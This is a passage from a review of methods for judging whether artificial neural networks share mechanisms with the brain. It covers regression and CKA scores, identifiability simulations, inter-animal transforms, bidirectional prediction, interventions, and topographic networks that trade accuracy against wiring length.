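The study is narrow. Jia reanalysed three existing collections of brain recordings made during natural speech, and most of the final results came from one of them. The six language models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and included several versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Jia says the result may not apply to larger models.

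The predictions were also poor before Jia applied any controls. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons. In most cases, then, there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain, so the study provides little evidence about published results in which language models predicted the brain well.

The tests may also be too strict. Jia compared each model with the best of at least eight types of control, and the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. In one of the three collections, recordings from one person failed the second requirement when Jia used them as a model of another person's brain. The method can give positive results, since it detected an artificial signal that Jia had planted and, in another collection, the similarity between repeated recordings. But if a human brain can fail the test, failing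 it is weak evidence that a model is unlike a brain.

Some of the controls also keep relevant information. Scrambled text, for example, still contains the original words. In Doerig and colleagues' experiment, scrambling a caption hardly changed its embedding, so scrambled captions would probably have predicted visual cortex almost as well as the originals. That would show that the match doesn't depend on grammar, but it could still depend on the meaning of the scene. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can remove some of the real similarity between language in brains and in models.

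Jia's results concern language, so they don't directly explain why so many networks predict visual cortex equally well. Slow changes over time are less of a problem in experiments with separate photographs, especially when researchers test predictions on new images and new people, as Storrs and colleagues did. But networks can also match brain responses to images for incidental reasons. Training increased the explained variation by 57 percent in that study, so the untrained networks must have explained nearly two-thirds as much as the trained ones. That part of the score doesn't come from learning to recognise objects, so researchers who want to attribute a network's score to its training should compare it with the score of an untrained copy, not with zero.

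## Can stricter comparisons of neural activity identify the mechanism?

When very different networks predict a brain area about equally well, the networks may all be equally good models, or the scores may be too crude to tell them apart. Brain data alone can't settle this, because nobody knows the brain's mechanism in enough detail to check the answer. But researchers can try the same methods on a system whose mechanism they know.

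### Replacing the brain with a known network

In *System identification of neural systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung first used regression to score convolutional networks and transformers on neural recordings from macaques. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT.

V1 was an exception. The three best networks there were VOneNets, whose designers built in known properties of V1, and they did significantly better than the others. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, also report that hand-designed filters for orientation and fineness of detail predicted V1 neurons much better than trained networks did. So regression scores can favour a more realistic model, at least where biologists already know enough to build one.

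Han and colleagues then replaced the brain recordings with the activity of a known network, the target, and checked whether the scores identified its design. They used six designs, including convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which is recurrent (it has feedback connections). The test was much easier than a real experiment because the data had no noise, the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer, and one candidate always had the target's design, though it had usually been trained from different starting weights.

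With regression, the right design usually scored highest, but in three of the targets a wrong design scored highest for several layers. For example, when the target was ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A researcher who got this result from a brain would wrongly conclude that the brain area uses feedback.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) did better, always giving the right design the highest score, although some wrong designs came close. The margin grew when the researchers used all the target's units instead of a sample, so recording from more neurons might help distinguish the designs.

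To measure how clearly a method favours the right design, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (*s*_right − *s*_wrong) / (*s*_right + *s*_wrong)

Here *s*_right is the score of the right design and *s*_wrong is the average score of the wrong ones. If the right design scores 0.80 and the wrong ones average 0.60, the index is 0.20 / 1.40, or 0.14. If the wrong ones average 0.78, the index is only 0.01. Because the index uses an average, it can be high even when a wrong design outscores the right one. Wrong designs with scores of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.45 also average 0.60, so the index is still 0.14.

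The index was higher for later layers, and higher for photographs and pictures of objects than for textures and visual noise. This matters because Brain-Score used textures and noise to compare networks with V1 and V2. But the researchers had only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds, so the smaller sample may explain part of the difference.

In a real experiment, no candidate is likely to be right in every detail. Researchers more often want to know something general, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. To imitate that situation, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding each target's exact design from the candidates. The two groups' scores overlapped for almost all layers, so someone who tested only a few networks could easily choose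 the wrong group.

They also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted activity in the macaque brain at least as well as it predicted activity in another AlexNet. So even if a brain area worked exactly like AlexNet, we shouldn't expect AlexNet to score much higher than it already does. Trying to raise regression scores further may not bring researchers closer to the right mechanism.

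### Adding realistic noise

Real data are noisy, which makes the mechanism harder to identify. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) added realistic noise to a similar test. It used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures instead of brain recordings, because the noise in choices is easier to simulate.

The test had three steps:

1. Fit each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices by finding the best linear transformation of one layer's activity.
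2. Use one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices that vary as much as people's do.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch, and see which one best predicts choices about new images.

The network that generated the choices should win the comparison, but it did so in fewer than 80 percent of the simulations, even with millions of choices. That is far better than the 5 percent expected from guessing, but the right network was always among the candidates. The mistakes were also systematic, as some networks tended to win when they had not generated the data.

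The main cause was the fitting. A flexible transformation changes which pictures a network treats as similar, and this can remove the differences that would have identified the network. But without fitting, the networks predicted people's choices less accurately. Avitan and Golan therefore describe a trade-off between predictive accuracy and identifiability.

### How strict should the mapping be?

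One stricter comparison allows only the transformations needed to predict one animal's brain activity from another's. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) call these the inter-animal transform class, which they define as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. A network passes if these functions map responses between it and an animal, in both directions, as accurately as they do between two animals.

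Pairing each neuron with exactly one neuron in another brain would be too strict, since one person's cortex can have twice as many neurons as another's. To find out what a suitable mapping looks like, Thobani and colleagues first studied a population of artificial "animals", which were copies of one network, each trained from different starting weights and on images in a different order.

Ordinary regression predicted one copy from another only moderately well in the middle layers. Thobani and colleagues traced this to the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Before this step, the sums in one copy were nearly a linear mixture of the sums in another. The activation function disrupted this relationship, but the sums in the next layer were nearly linearly related again. They call this alternation "zippering".

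Their network used the softplus function, ln(1 + *e*ˣ), which turns negative sums into small positive activities. Suppose two units in the first copy have sums of 3 and 1 for one image, and 1 and 3 for another. A unit in the second copy has the first unit's sum minus the second's, so its sum is 2 for the first image and −2 for the second. After softplus, the first copy's units have activities of 3.05 and 1.31 for the first image, and 1.31 and 3.05 for the second. The second copy's unit has activities of 2.13 and 0.13, but subtracting the first copy's activities gives 1.74 and −1.74. Other weights could fit these two images, but no weighted sum would be exactly right for all images.

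The remedy, which the researchers call the zippering transform, has three steps:

1. Undo the activation function in the first copy, which recovers the sums 3 and 1.
2. Apply a fitted linear mapping, in this case subtraction, which gives 2.
3. Apply the activation function again, which gives 2.13, the correct activity.

This mapping predicted the copies much better than ordinary regression did. A far more flexible mapping, a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, did not do substantially better. Ordinary regression doesn't undo the activation function, which may also help explain why one AlexNet predicts another no better than it predicts a brain.

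A good mapping must also distinguish different parts of a system. Thobani and colleagues measured this specificity with a silhouette score, (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). Here *a* is the average dissimilarity between a layer's responses in one copy of the network and the same layer's responses in other copies, and *b* is the average dissimilarity between that layer's responses and those of different layers. The invented numbers below show how a mapping can be too strict or too loose.

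| Mapping | Same layer, *a* | Different layers, *b* | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Suitable | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Too loose | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

In the simulation, the strict mapping made even the same layer look different in different copies, while the loose one made different layers look alike. The zippering transform had higher specificity than both the seven-layer network and soft matching, a strict method that pairs individual units as closely as it can.

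Results from real animals were less clear. In recordings from six brain areas of 31 mice, an approximate zippering transform predicted one mouse's neural activity from that of other mice better than ordinary regression did, and soft matching did worst. In human fMRI, zippering did not improve on ridge regression, perhaps because each voxel pools the activity of so many neurons. So for human fMRI, the best available estimate of the inter-animal transform class is ridge regression, which researchers already used, but they now have to apply it in both directions.

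The specificity test shows that a mapping can distinguish V1 from V4, which is easier than distinguishing two rival models of V4. The approach also treats any difference between animals as irrelevant to the mechanism. That is reasonable for differences in the number of neurons. But differences in connection strength, like those between the lobster circuits, may matter, and a comparison based on what all animals share will ignore them.

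### Predicting the network from the brain

Mapping a network and a brain area onto each other in both directions reveals content that the network has and the brain area lacks. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar used recordings from macaque IT to predict the activity of individual network units. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, and 300 more that showed the objects as drawings, outlines or other artistic variations.

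Networks that explained about half of the variation in IT often contained many units whose activity could not be predicted from the IT recordings. The electrodes may have missed the relevant neurons. But when the researchers predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, they found no such asymmetry, although those recordings were also incomplete. This makes missing neurons a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because electrodes in similar places in two monkeys may miss the same kinds of neuron.

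The units that IT activity could predict also predicted behaviour better than the other units did. Kar concludes that the networks solve visual tasks partly by strategies that the brain may not use. The units that IT could not predict are good evidence that the networks carry extra content, but these units might hardly affect the networks' answers. To show that the strategy differs, researchers would also need to show that the networks rely on these units for the task.

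*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) uses a combined score that penalises a difference between the two directions. It also recalculates the scores separately for the 20 percent of units that the brain predicts best and the 20 percent it predicts worst. This is useful because a network with a mediocre average could contain one part that closely matches the brain and another that doesn't match it at all.

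Researchers usually predict human fMRI responses from a network's activity. Thobani and colleagues found that the reverse test, predicting a network's activity from fMRI, distinguished several networks that the usual test could not. For example, a topographic network, whose units have positions on a simulated cortical surface, scored better on the reverse test. A network could still score well on both tests without using the same steps as the brain.

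### Using a second brain as the standard

Researchers also need to decide how closely a network must match a brain. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a network should differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. NeuroAI is the field that uses artificial networks to study the brain. A model of a whole organism would also have to match the organism's behaviour, but researchers can test a model of one brain area on neural activity alone.

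The researcher first chooses a measure of distance, such as one based on regression or representational similarity analysis (RSA). With recordings from eight people, there are 28 distances between pairs of people and eight between the network and a person. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger.

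Measured against the agreement between individuals, networks are closer to the brain than the usual noise ceiling suggests, because that ceiling is typically higher. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90 percent of this agreement for common recordings from macaque IT and human visual cortex. They fall much further short of it for an area of the monkey's frontal lobe and for human hearing.

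Poor data can make the test too easy to pass. Noise and small samples reduce the measured agreement between brains, which lowers the standard the network has to meet. Finding no statistical difference is also weak evidence when there are few animals. Two monkeys provide one distance between brains and two between the network and a brain, too few for a test of this kind to find a difference. Feather and colleagues accept that scarce data can make the test too lenient, and recommend checking whether agreement between animals rises as researchers add neurons, images and repeats.

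A network can even match people better than they match each other, because it may resemble an average brain, without any one person's peculiarities. The result also depends on the measure of distance. Networks A and B from the earlier example, which have different units, would both pass if the measure ignored linear mixing. Feather and colleagues regard the freedom to choose a measure as a strength, since researchers can test each kind of similarity separately, but saying that a network "passed" means little without naming the measure.

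Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, show how much the choice of measure affects the result. They compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. The best networks equalled or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every visual region when compared by regression, but not when compared by representational similarity analysis (RSA).

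Höfling and colleagues then also required a network layer to match how well a brain region predicts activity in every visual region. They measured this by using one person's activity in a region, such as V1, to predict another person's activity in all the visual regions. Each region's list of scores was distinctive and similar in different people. A layer that resembles V1 should produce nearly the same list as V1, predicting V1 well and later areas less well, because later areas respond to more complex features.

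Networks with equal scores for a region often produced very different lists, and none of their lists matched the human lists as well as the human lists matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learned from video, had the highest overall scores but did poorly on this test for most regions. A layer that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well may be useful for prediction, but it's probably a poor model of V1.

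This test rules out many candidates that tie on ordinary scores. But it uses only similarities between patterns of activity, so two networks could reproduce the same list by different steps. Höfling and colleagues say that claims about mechanism also need causal tests.

### Which parts of the response does a network predict?

Two networks can have the same overall accuracy while predicting different parts of a brain area's response. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to detect this. They used fMRI recordings of areas V1 to V4 in eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times.

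If an area has 500 voxels, each photograph produces a pattern of 500 responses. Some combinations of voxels respond consistently when the person sees the photograph again, while others mostly reflect noise. The method finds the consistent combinations and checks which of them a prediction recovers:

1. Divide the repeats into two halves and predict one half from the other. Do this for many different divisions, and find the directions, meaning combinations of voxels, that the predictions recover consistently.
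2. Predict the same person's responses from a network or from another person's brain, and find all the patterns that those predictions can form.
3. For each consistent direction, measure how much of it lies within those patterns.

The coverage of a direction **u** is ‖Qᵀ**u**‖², where **u** is a unit vector and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the predicted patterns. Coverage is 1 if **u** lies within that span, and 0 if **u** is perpendicular to it, in which case the predictions can't vary along **u**. If all the predictions lie along a single line at 45 degrees to **u**, the coverage is 0.5.

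When the researchers predicted one person's brain activity from another's, average coverage was 0.959 for the most consistent direction and 0.868 for the top ten, weighted toward the more consistent ones. They then compared trained networks with untrained networks of the same design. In 29 pairs, the two networks predicted brain activity almost equally well, with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. But in 23 of these pairs, the networks' average coverage differed more than in 90 percent of comparable pairs of human brains. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23.

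Two networks with the same score may recover different parts of the response. This helps explain why untrained networks sometimes score so well. But it is still much easier to tell a trained network from an untrained one than to choose between two trained networks with different mechanisms.

Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy. A network's predictions might vary along the right direction but be wrong about which photographs produce high values. Nakamura and colleagues therefore report coverage alongside accuracy. They describe high coverage as evidence about a particular area, dataset and type of mapping, not about the whole network.

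### Limiting the number of units

Ordinary regression may combine thousands of units to predict one neuron, but a sparse mapping allows only a few. Yerxa and colleagues chose the units with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets many weights to exactly zero. They then refitted the remaining units with ridge regression, and repeated the procedure with limits from 5 to 1,000 units.

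In the earlier example, networks A and B both predicted a neuron perfectly, although only A had a unit that behaved like it. If the prediction can use only one unit, A still predicts the neuron perfectly, but either unit of B explains only half of the neuron's variation. A sparse mapping can therefore distinguish networks that ordinary regression can't.

Yerxa and colleagues applied the method to recordings from single neurons in macaque V1, V2 and V4. Trained networks were generally easiest to distinguish from an untrained network when the mapping could use only a few units. In V1, the untrained network scored close to a network trained to label photographs only when the mapping could use hundreds of units. This suggests that part of the untrained network's ordinary score comes from combining many loosely related units to predict each neuron's response.

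The method makes sense only if individual neurons are the right units to compare. If two animals carry the same information in different mixtures of neurons, a sparse mapping will make even their brains look different. Thobani and colleagues found this kind of problem in human fMRI, where sparse regression predicted one person's brain activity from another's less accurately than ridge regression did, and was also worse at telling brain areas apart.

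The two results don't necessarily conflict. Predicting a whole voxel may require many units even if single neurons correspond closely. Researchers could test this by measuring how many neurons in one animal they need to predict a single neuron in another. Until they do, they have no better reason to set the limit at five units than at 500.

Even a perfect match with one unit would not identify the mechanism. It would show that the network and the brain both produce a certain response, but not which earlier responses cause it or how later stages use it.

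### Putting brain activity into a network

All these comparisons use activity that researchers only observe. In an intervention, researchers change something inside a system or choose its input to produce a particular effect, then check whether the result matches the model's prediction. Correlated activity doesn't necessarily affect behaviour, so interventions can provide evidence that researchers can't get from a better correlation.

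Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, replaced a network's activity with brain activity. If a layer plays the same role as V4, for example, then V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should make the network output "car", even though the network receives no image.

The researchers used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and recordings from two human fMRI studies and one macaque study. First they fitted a linear mapping from brain activity to the activity of a chosen layer. Then they used this mapping to convert brain activity for new images, put the result into the layer and ran the rest of the network. The network identified objects better than chance using activity from every human visual area they tested.

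Ordinary comparisons usually pair early brain areas with early layers, but in this test every area, even V1, worked best with a late layer. Sexton and Love suggest that activity in early areas mostly reflects simple features of the image, but these areas also receive information about objects through feedback from later areas.

The timing of activity in the macaque recordings supports this. At first, overall activity in V4 helped to predict later activity in IT. But for the information that the network could use to identify objects, IT at first helped to predict V4. This is still evidence from prediction, since the researchers did not block the feedback.

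Another explanation is that recordings from early areas are too poor to drive early layers, or that errors there grow through the network. Sexton and Love replied that noise added to early layers shrank in later ones, and that early layers worked best when they used the image's pixels instead of brain activity. These checks make a general bias against early layers less likely. Early layers might still need more detailed recordings than a few hundred electrodes or a set of voxels can provide.

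The shrinking noise also makes the test less demanding, because if later layers correct errors, even a rough imitation of the right activity may produce the right answer. A successful substitution shows that the network can use information from the brain area after a linear translation, but not that the rest of the brain uses the same information or would process it the way the network's later layers do.

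### Driving neurons with designed images

Researchers can also use a network to control neural activity. They search for an image that the network predicts will make a particular neuron fire strongly, then show it to an animal and record the response. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, Bashivan and colleagues used this method to create texture-like patterns for sites in monkey V4. The patterns raised firing rates 39 percent above the highest rates that natural images produced.

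This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the designed images are unlike those used to fit the model. A network that had only learned regularities in ordinary photographs would probably fail. But controlling a neuron's activity depends on accurate predictions, not on a shared mechanism. A thermostat can control a room's temperature using a very simple model of how the room gains and loses heat. Similarly, several networks with different designs might all be used to find images that drive the same neuron.

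The method would be more informative if researchers used images designed so that rival networks predict different responses, as Han and colleagues recommend. For example, some networks combine distant parts of an image at an early stage, while early units in a convolutional network each receive input from only a small patch. An experimenter could change a distant part of the image and check whether this alters a neuron's response to the part near the centre. If it does, a model whose units receive input only from small patches at that stage is wrong, however high its average score. But feedback from later stages could produce the same effect, so the experimenter would also need to measure how quickly it appears.

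### Matching the effects of damage

A third kind of intervention is to damage the network and the brain in corresponding places and compare the effects. Damage can distinguish systems that otherwise look alike, as it did with the two multiplying machines. It could also distinguish lobster circuits with almost identical activity. Cutting a connection changes nothing in a circuit where its strength is already zero, but it may disrupt the rhythm in a circuit where the same connection is strong.

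To test a vision network, researchers could remove the units that best match a brain area that responds to faces, and temporarily silence that area in an animal. If the network and the brain work alike, both should lose accuracy on the same images. A general loss of accuracy would be weak evidence, since removing enough units makes any network worse. A detailed match would be much stronger evidence, for example if both lost the same amount of accuracy on faces, the same smaller amount on similar objects and none on anything else.

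To run this test, researchers have to decide which units correspond to the area, normally using one of the mappings above. If the mapping is wrong, a network with the right mechanism could fail the test. Damage can also have indirect effects. Silencing one area changes the input to others, and after a permanent injury the brain may reorganise, while a network with fixed weights does not. Short, reversible silencing avoids most reorganisation, but researchers can rarely do it in people.

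Even a close match would support a shared mechanism only at the scale of the damage. If removing a whole layer has the same effect as silencing a whole brain area, the layer and the area may do the same job within the larger system, but they could do it by different steps. Finding those steps would require smaller interventions on particular groups of cells or connections. Such interventions are easy in a network, but in a brain they depend on how precisely researchers can target the cells.

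## What does a match in wiring length and spatial layout add?

Most of the comparisons so far don't depend on where the neurons or units are. But neurons have positions in the brain, and their connections take up space. Some researchers therefore give a network's units positions on a simulated piece of cortex, and check whether the network develops the same spatial patterns as a brain or needs as little wiring. Wiring length is the total length of the connections a system needs, given its units' positions. It is a physical property, so a functionalist would expect it to matter only if it changes how the system does its task.

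### Why brains save wire but keep some long connections

Nerve fibres need material, space and energy, and long fibres need more of each. An animal whose neurons connect mostly to their neighbours can therefore have a smaller and lighter brain. Anatomists have argued since the 1890s that the brain's layout reduces the length of fibre it needs, a principle neuroscientists call wiring economy. Brain regions that lie close together are more likely to share a direct connection, and their activity is more alike (Beyh, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*).

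If saving wire were all that mattered, each neuron would connect only to its nearest neighbours, and signals would need many steps to cross the brain. Suppose nine neurons lie in a row, one millimetre apart, and each connects only to the next. They need 8 millimetres of wire, and a signal takes eight steps from one end to the other. Linking the two ends doubles the wire to 16 millimetres but puts every neuron within four steps of every other.

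Real brains also have a minority of long fibres, despite the extra material and energy these need. Their regions form clusters with dense local wiring, and a few highly connected regions, or hubs, bring together information from different clusters.

### The same function in two layouts

Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, lie on a line one millimetre apart, and the only connections are from A to B and from C to D. In the order A, B, C, D, each connection is 1 millimetre long, so the network needs 2 millimetres of wire. In the order A, C, B, D, each connection is 2 millimetres long, so the network needs 4. The connections and their strengths are the same, so the network computes the same thing in either order. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 need 2 millimetres and the other 16 need 4.

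Nobody could work out a network's wiring length from what it computes. Two networks with equal wiring length can also compute different things, because wiring length doesn't depend on how strong the connections are. In a real brain, signals take longer to travel along longer fibres, which could matter for a task that requires precise timing. Apart from such delays, layout affects function only where it shapes what the system learns.

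The spatial layout of a network's units can easily change how it solves a task. If four units are in the order A, C, B, D before training, and training penalises long connections, the network will tend to connect A with C and B with D wherever the task allows. B may then never receive A's signal, and the trained network may solve the task differently.

### Training a network on a cortical sheet

Neurons in the visual cortex form maps, arranged by what they respond to. In V1, neurons' preferred edge orientation changes gradually across the surface, and all the orientations meet at points called pinwheels. In higher visual areas, neurons that respond most to faces, bodies, places or written words cluster in separate patches.

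Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, tried to produce both kinds of map with one training rule. They used a topographic network, whose neighbouring units learn to respond alike. They built it in five steps:

1. Train ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on photographs without any spatial rule. This copy serves only to arrange the units.
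2. Give every layer except the first its own flat sheet, and place units that respond to neighbouring parts of the image near each other. The sheet for the layer that represents V1 covers 13 square centimetres, the average area of human V1 that handles the central seven degrees of vision.
3. Swap random pairs of units within a small neighbourhood, and undo any swap that makes neighbours respond less alike to striped patterns. Do this 500 times in each of 10,000 randomly chosen neighbourhoods.
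4. Fix the positions permanently and reset all the weights to random values.
5. Train the network again, this time to reduce a task loss and a spatial loss together.

The swapping is necessary because units in a convolutional network share weights. Changing one unit's weights also changes those of many distant units, so in most arrangements the network could never form a smooth map.

The task loss needs no labels. It is low when the network gives similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. To calculate the spatial loss, the researchers take every pair of units in a neighbourhood and find two numbers: the correlation between the units' responses, and their closeness, 1 / (*d* + 1), where *d* is the distance between them. Then

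spatial loss = 1 − correlation(response correlations, closeness)

total loss = task loss + 0.25 × (sum of the spatial losses of all layers)

Suppose three units lie at 0, 1 and 3 millimetres along a line. The three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 millimetres apart, so their closeness is 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. If the responses of these pairs correlate at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the spatial loss is about 0.01. If they correlate at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the units furthest apart respond most alike, and the spatial loss is about 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. With the weight of 0.25, the first pattern adds almost nothing to the total loss and the second adds 0.49.

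Nothing in this formula refers to the length of a connection. The training rewards smoothness, and any saving in wire is a side effect.

### How the maps compare with real ones

Margalit and colleagues compared their network with versions that had a spatial weight of zero ("task only") and with untrained versions. They also tested a self-organising map, an older kind of model that arranges hand-chosen features so that similar ones lie together. The table shows the results for V1, with the range over several training runs. A smoothness of zero means neighbouring units are no more alike than distant ones. Pinwheel density is the number of pinwheels in a square whose side is the distance between columns with the same preferred orientation.

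| | Macaque V1 | Topographic network | Task only | Untrained | Self-organising map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.92 |
| Pinwheel density | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0 | 3.7–4.5 |
| Units sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% | 1–3% | 0% |

The spatial loss made the map much more like a macaque's, but it also reduced the share of sharply tuned units, which was closer to the macaque's in the task-only networks. On pinwheels, the self-organising map came about as close to the macaque as the topographic network did, although it had no sharply tuned units and had not learned from photographs.

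In a later layer, the topographic network formed patches that responded most to faces, bodies, places or written characters. Their number and size did not differ significantly from those in fMRI recordings of eight people. The task-only and untrained networks had no such patches. Units that responded most to faces tended to lie near those that responded most to bodies, as in people. But the network also had patches for objects, which people lacked, and a large place patch between face patches, an arrangement that does not occur in people.

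The researchers chose the spatial weight of 0.25 by checking which value gave the most brain-like maps, so it is not fully independent of these results. This resembles the tuning that weakened the evidence from grid cells, but the evidence here is stronger because a single number had to suit several measures in two brain areas. Most of the measures were best at 0.25, and the rest at lower values. The training task also mattered, since no category patches appeared when the researchers kept the same spatial weight but trained the network to label photographs.

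### Whether the layout changed what the network learned

The spatial loss changed the network's activity as well as its arrangement. Effective dimensionality measures roughly how many independent patterns a set of responses contains. It was 16.7 in the human higher visual area, 13.2 in the topographic network and 27.8 in the same network without the spatial loss.

Ordinary regression didn't detect this difference, and topographic and non-topographic networks predicted neurons about equally well. When Margalit and colleagues paired each unit with a single voxel, the topographic network matched the brain substantially better than the others, and the match was best at a spatial weight of 0.25. A topographic network also did better in the inter-animal comparison by Thobani and colleagues when they predicted network activity from fMRI. So layout can help distinguish networks that score about equally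 on regression. But part of this advantage may come from fMRI itself, because a voxel pools the activity of many neighbouring neurons and the spatial loss makes each unit respond more like the average of its neighbours.

The smoother network was less accurate. A simple classifier trained on its output labelled 43.9 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for one trained on the output of the task-only version.

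The researchers tested whether smoothness shortens wiring by taking the units in two adjacent layers that responded most strongly to a photograph. They added imaginary fibres between the layers until every active unit in the earlier layer was close enough to a fibre, then added up the lengths. Networks with a higher spatial weight needed less fibre because their active units formed clusters that a few fibres could serve. Accuracy fell as the wiring became shorter, and the researchers suggest that the visual system strikes a similar balance between accuracy and wiring length.

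This is an estimate of how much wire a brain with such maps might need. Training could not shorten the network's own connections, because the design determines which units connect and the positions stay fixed. The estimate also depends on where the sheets lie relative to each other. The researchers had no reason to prefer one arrangement, so they averaged over four. The network has no connections within a layer, so it can't show whether smooth maps reduce the wiring within a layer, where much of the brain's wiring is.

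### Penalising the connections themselves

A more direct approach is to make training reduce the length of the connections. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) did this in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*. They used an ordinary convolutional network for the early stages of vision and added three layers to represent successive parts of IT, with the units of each layer on a square grid. A connection of length *D* and weight *W* had a penalty of

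*D*² × *W*² / (1 + *W*²)

Doubling the length of a connection makes the penalty four times as large. The part that depends on *W* rises from 0 towards 1 as the connection gets stronger, reaching 0.5 at a weight of 1 and 0.9 at a weight of 3. Training reduced the sum of these penalties together with the errors in recognising faces, objects and scenes.

The penalty alone produced only weak maps. This makes sense, because neighbouring units can have short wires without responding alike. Two neighbours can receive equally short connections from the same unit in the layer below, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. They then respond in opposite ways without using any extra wire.

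Connections between cortical areas come mostly from excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of the cells they reach. When Blauch and colleagues allowed only positive weights between layers, their network formed clear patches for faces, objects and scenes. Giving each layer separate excitatory and inhibitory units also helped, though less. So in this model, wiring economy explains the maps only when combined with another biological detail.

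Blauch and colleagues' network lost very little accuracy when they penalized its wiring cost. On the trend across the penalties they tried, a penalty ten times as strong reduced the wiring cost by about 94 percent and accuracy by less than half a percent of its value. Some of the saving came from weaker connections instead of shorter ones. When they kept only the strongest 1 percent of connections, the average squared length of those connections fell at first as the penalty increased, but then levelled off and rose. The loss of accuracy was much smaller than in Margalit and colleagues' network, but the comparison is unfair because Blauch and colleagues left the early stages of vision unconstrained.

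Networks can therefore develop similar maps in different ways. One training rule makes neighbouring units respond alike, and another shortens connections while allowing only positive weights between layers. Even a self-organising map has pinwheels. A brain-like map is weak evidence about what produced it, just as a correct answer is weak evidence about the steps behind it. Finer measurements can also reveal differences between similar maps. When Margalit and colleagues tested a version of Blauch and colleagues' network, it had more than twice as many category patches as people have.

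A network with a layout can also predict which abilities a patient will lose together after a stroke, which an ordinary network can't. A stroke usually destroys tissue that lies together, so the prediction requires knowing which units are neighbours. Blauch and colleagues removed a circle containing 20 percent of the units in the last layer, centred on the face patch. The network became much worse at recognising faces and slightly worse at recognising objects and scenes. Damage to the object or scene patch likewise impaired recognition of the patch's own category most. Researchers could compare this pattern in detail with patients' deficits.

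The location of the patches is a harder test. Face patches are in much the same place in different people, but in Blauch and colleagues' network their arrangement changed with the random starting weights. The researchers suggest that in people, the locations are determined by connections to the rest of the brain, such as those between face areas and areas involved in social behaviour. If so, no model of the visual cortex alone will put the patches in the right places for the right reason.

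### Whether layout affects behaviour

A convolutional network looks for the same features everywhere in the image, so it is a poor model for studying how layout affects behaviour. People see better in some parts of the visual field than in others, and they recognise many objects more easily in the places where those objects usually appear. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) built a network in which every unit learns its own weights, and a smoothness loss keeps the weights of neighbouring units similar.

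Thirty people viewed objects from 16 categories, each shown for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen. The researchers mapped how accurately people recognised each category at each position, and made the same maps for the networks. Maps from the networks with the strongest smoothness loss correlated with the human maps at 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the same design without the loss and 0.10 for convolutional networks. The improvement over convolutional networks came partly from the smoothness loss, but more from letting each unit learn its own weights.

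This is evidence that layout can make a network's behaviour more human-like, though the best result is still far below the noise ceiling of 0.87. But a good match in layout doesn't guarantee a match in behaviour. Margalit and colleagues' network has realistic orientation maps and category patches, yet it correlated with the human accuracy maps at −0.08. It shares weights across the image, so it can't easily develop preferences for particular places.

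Lu and colleagues' networks were also less accurate than convolutional networks, at about 36 percent versus 43 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from giving up shared weights, because the version without the smoothness loss reached only 37 percent.

### Networks with the brain's own distances

Similar methods work for recurrent networks. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) gave the units of such networks positions in space and penalised long-range communication while the networks learned a task. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work and reports that the networks still did the task well and became sparse, modular and small-world. Sparse networks have few strong connections, modular ones have groups of units that connect mostly within the group, and small-world ones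 combine dense local clusters with short routes between distant units. Brains have all these properties, and pressure to limit wiring may help to explain why. But a network can share the brain's general pattern of wiring without any unit corresponding to a particular brain region.

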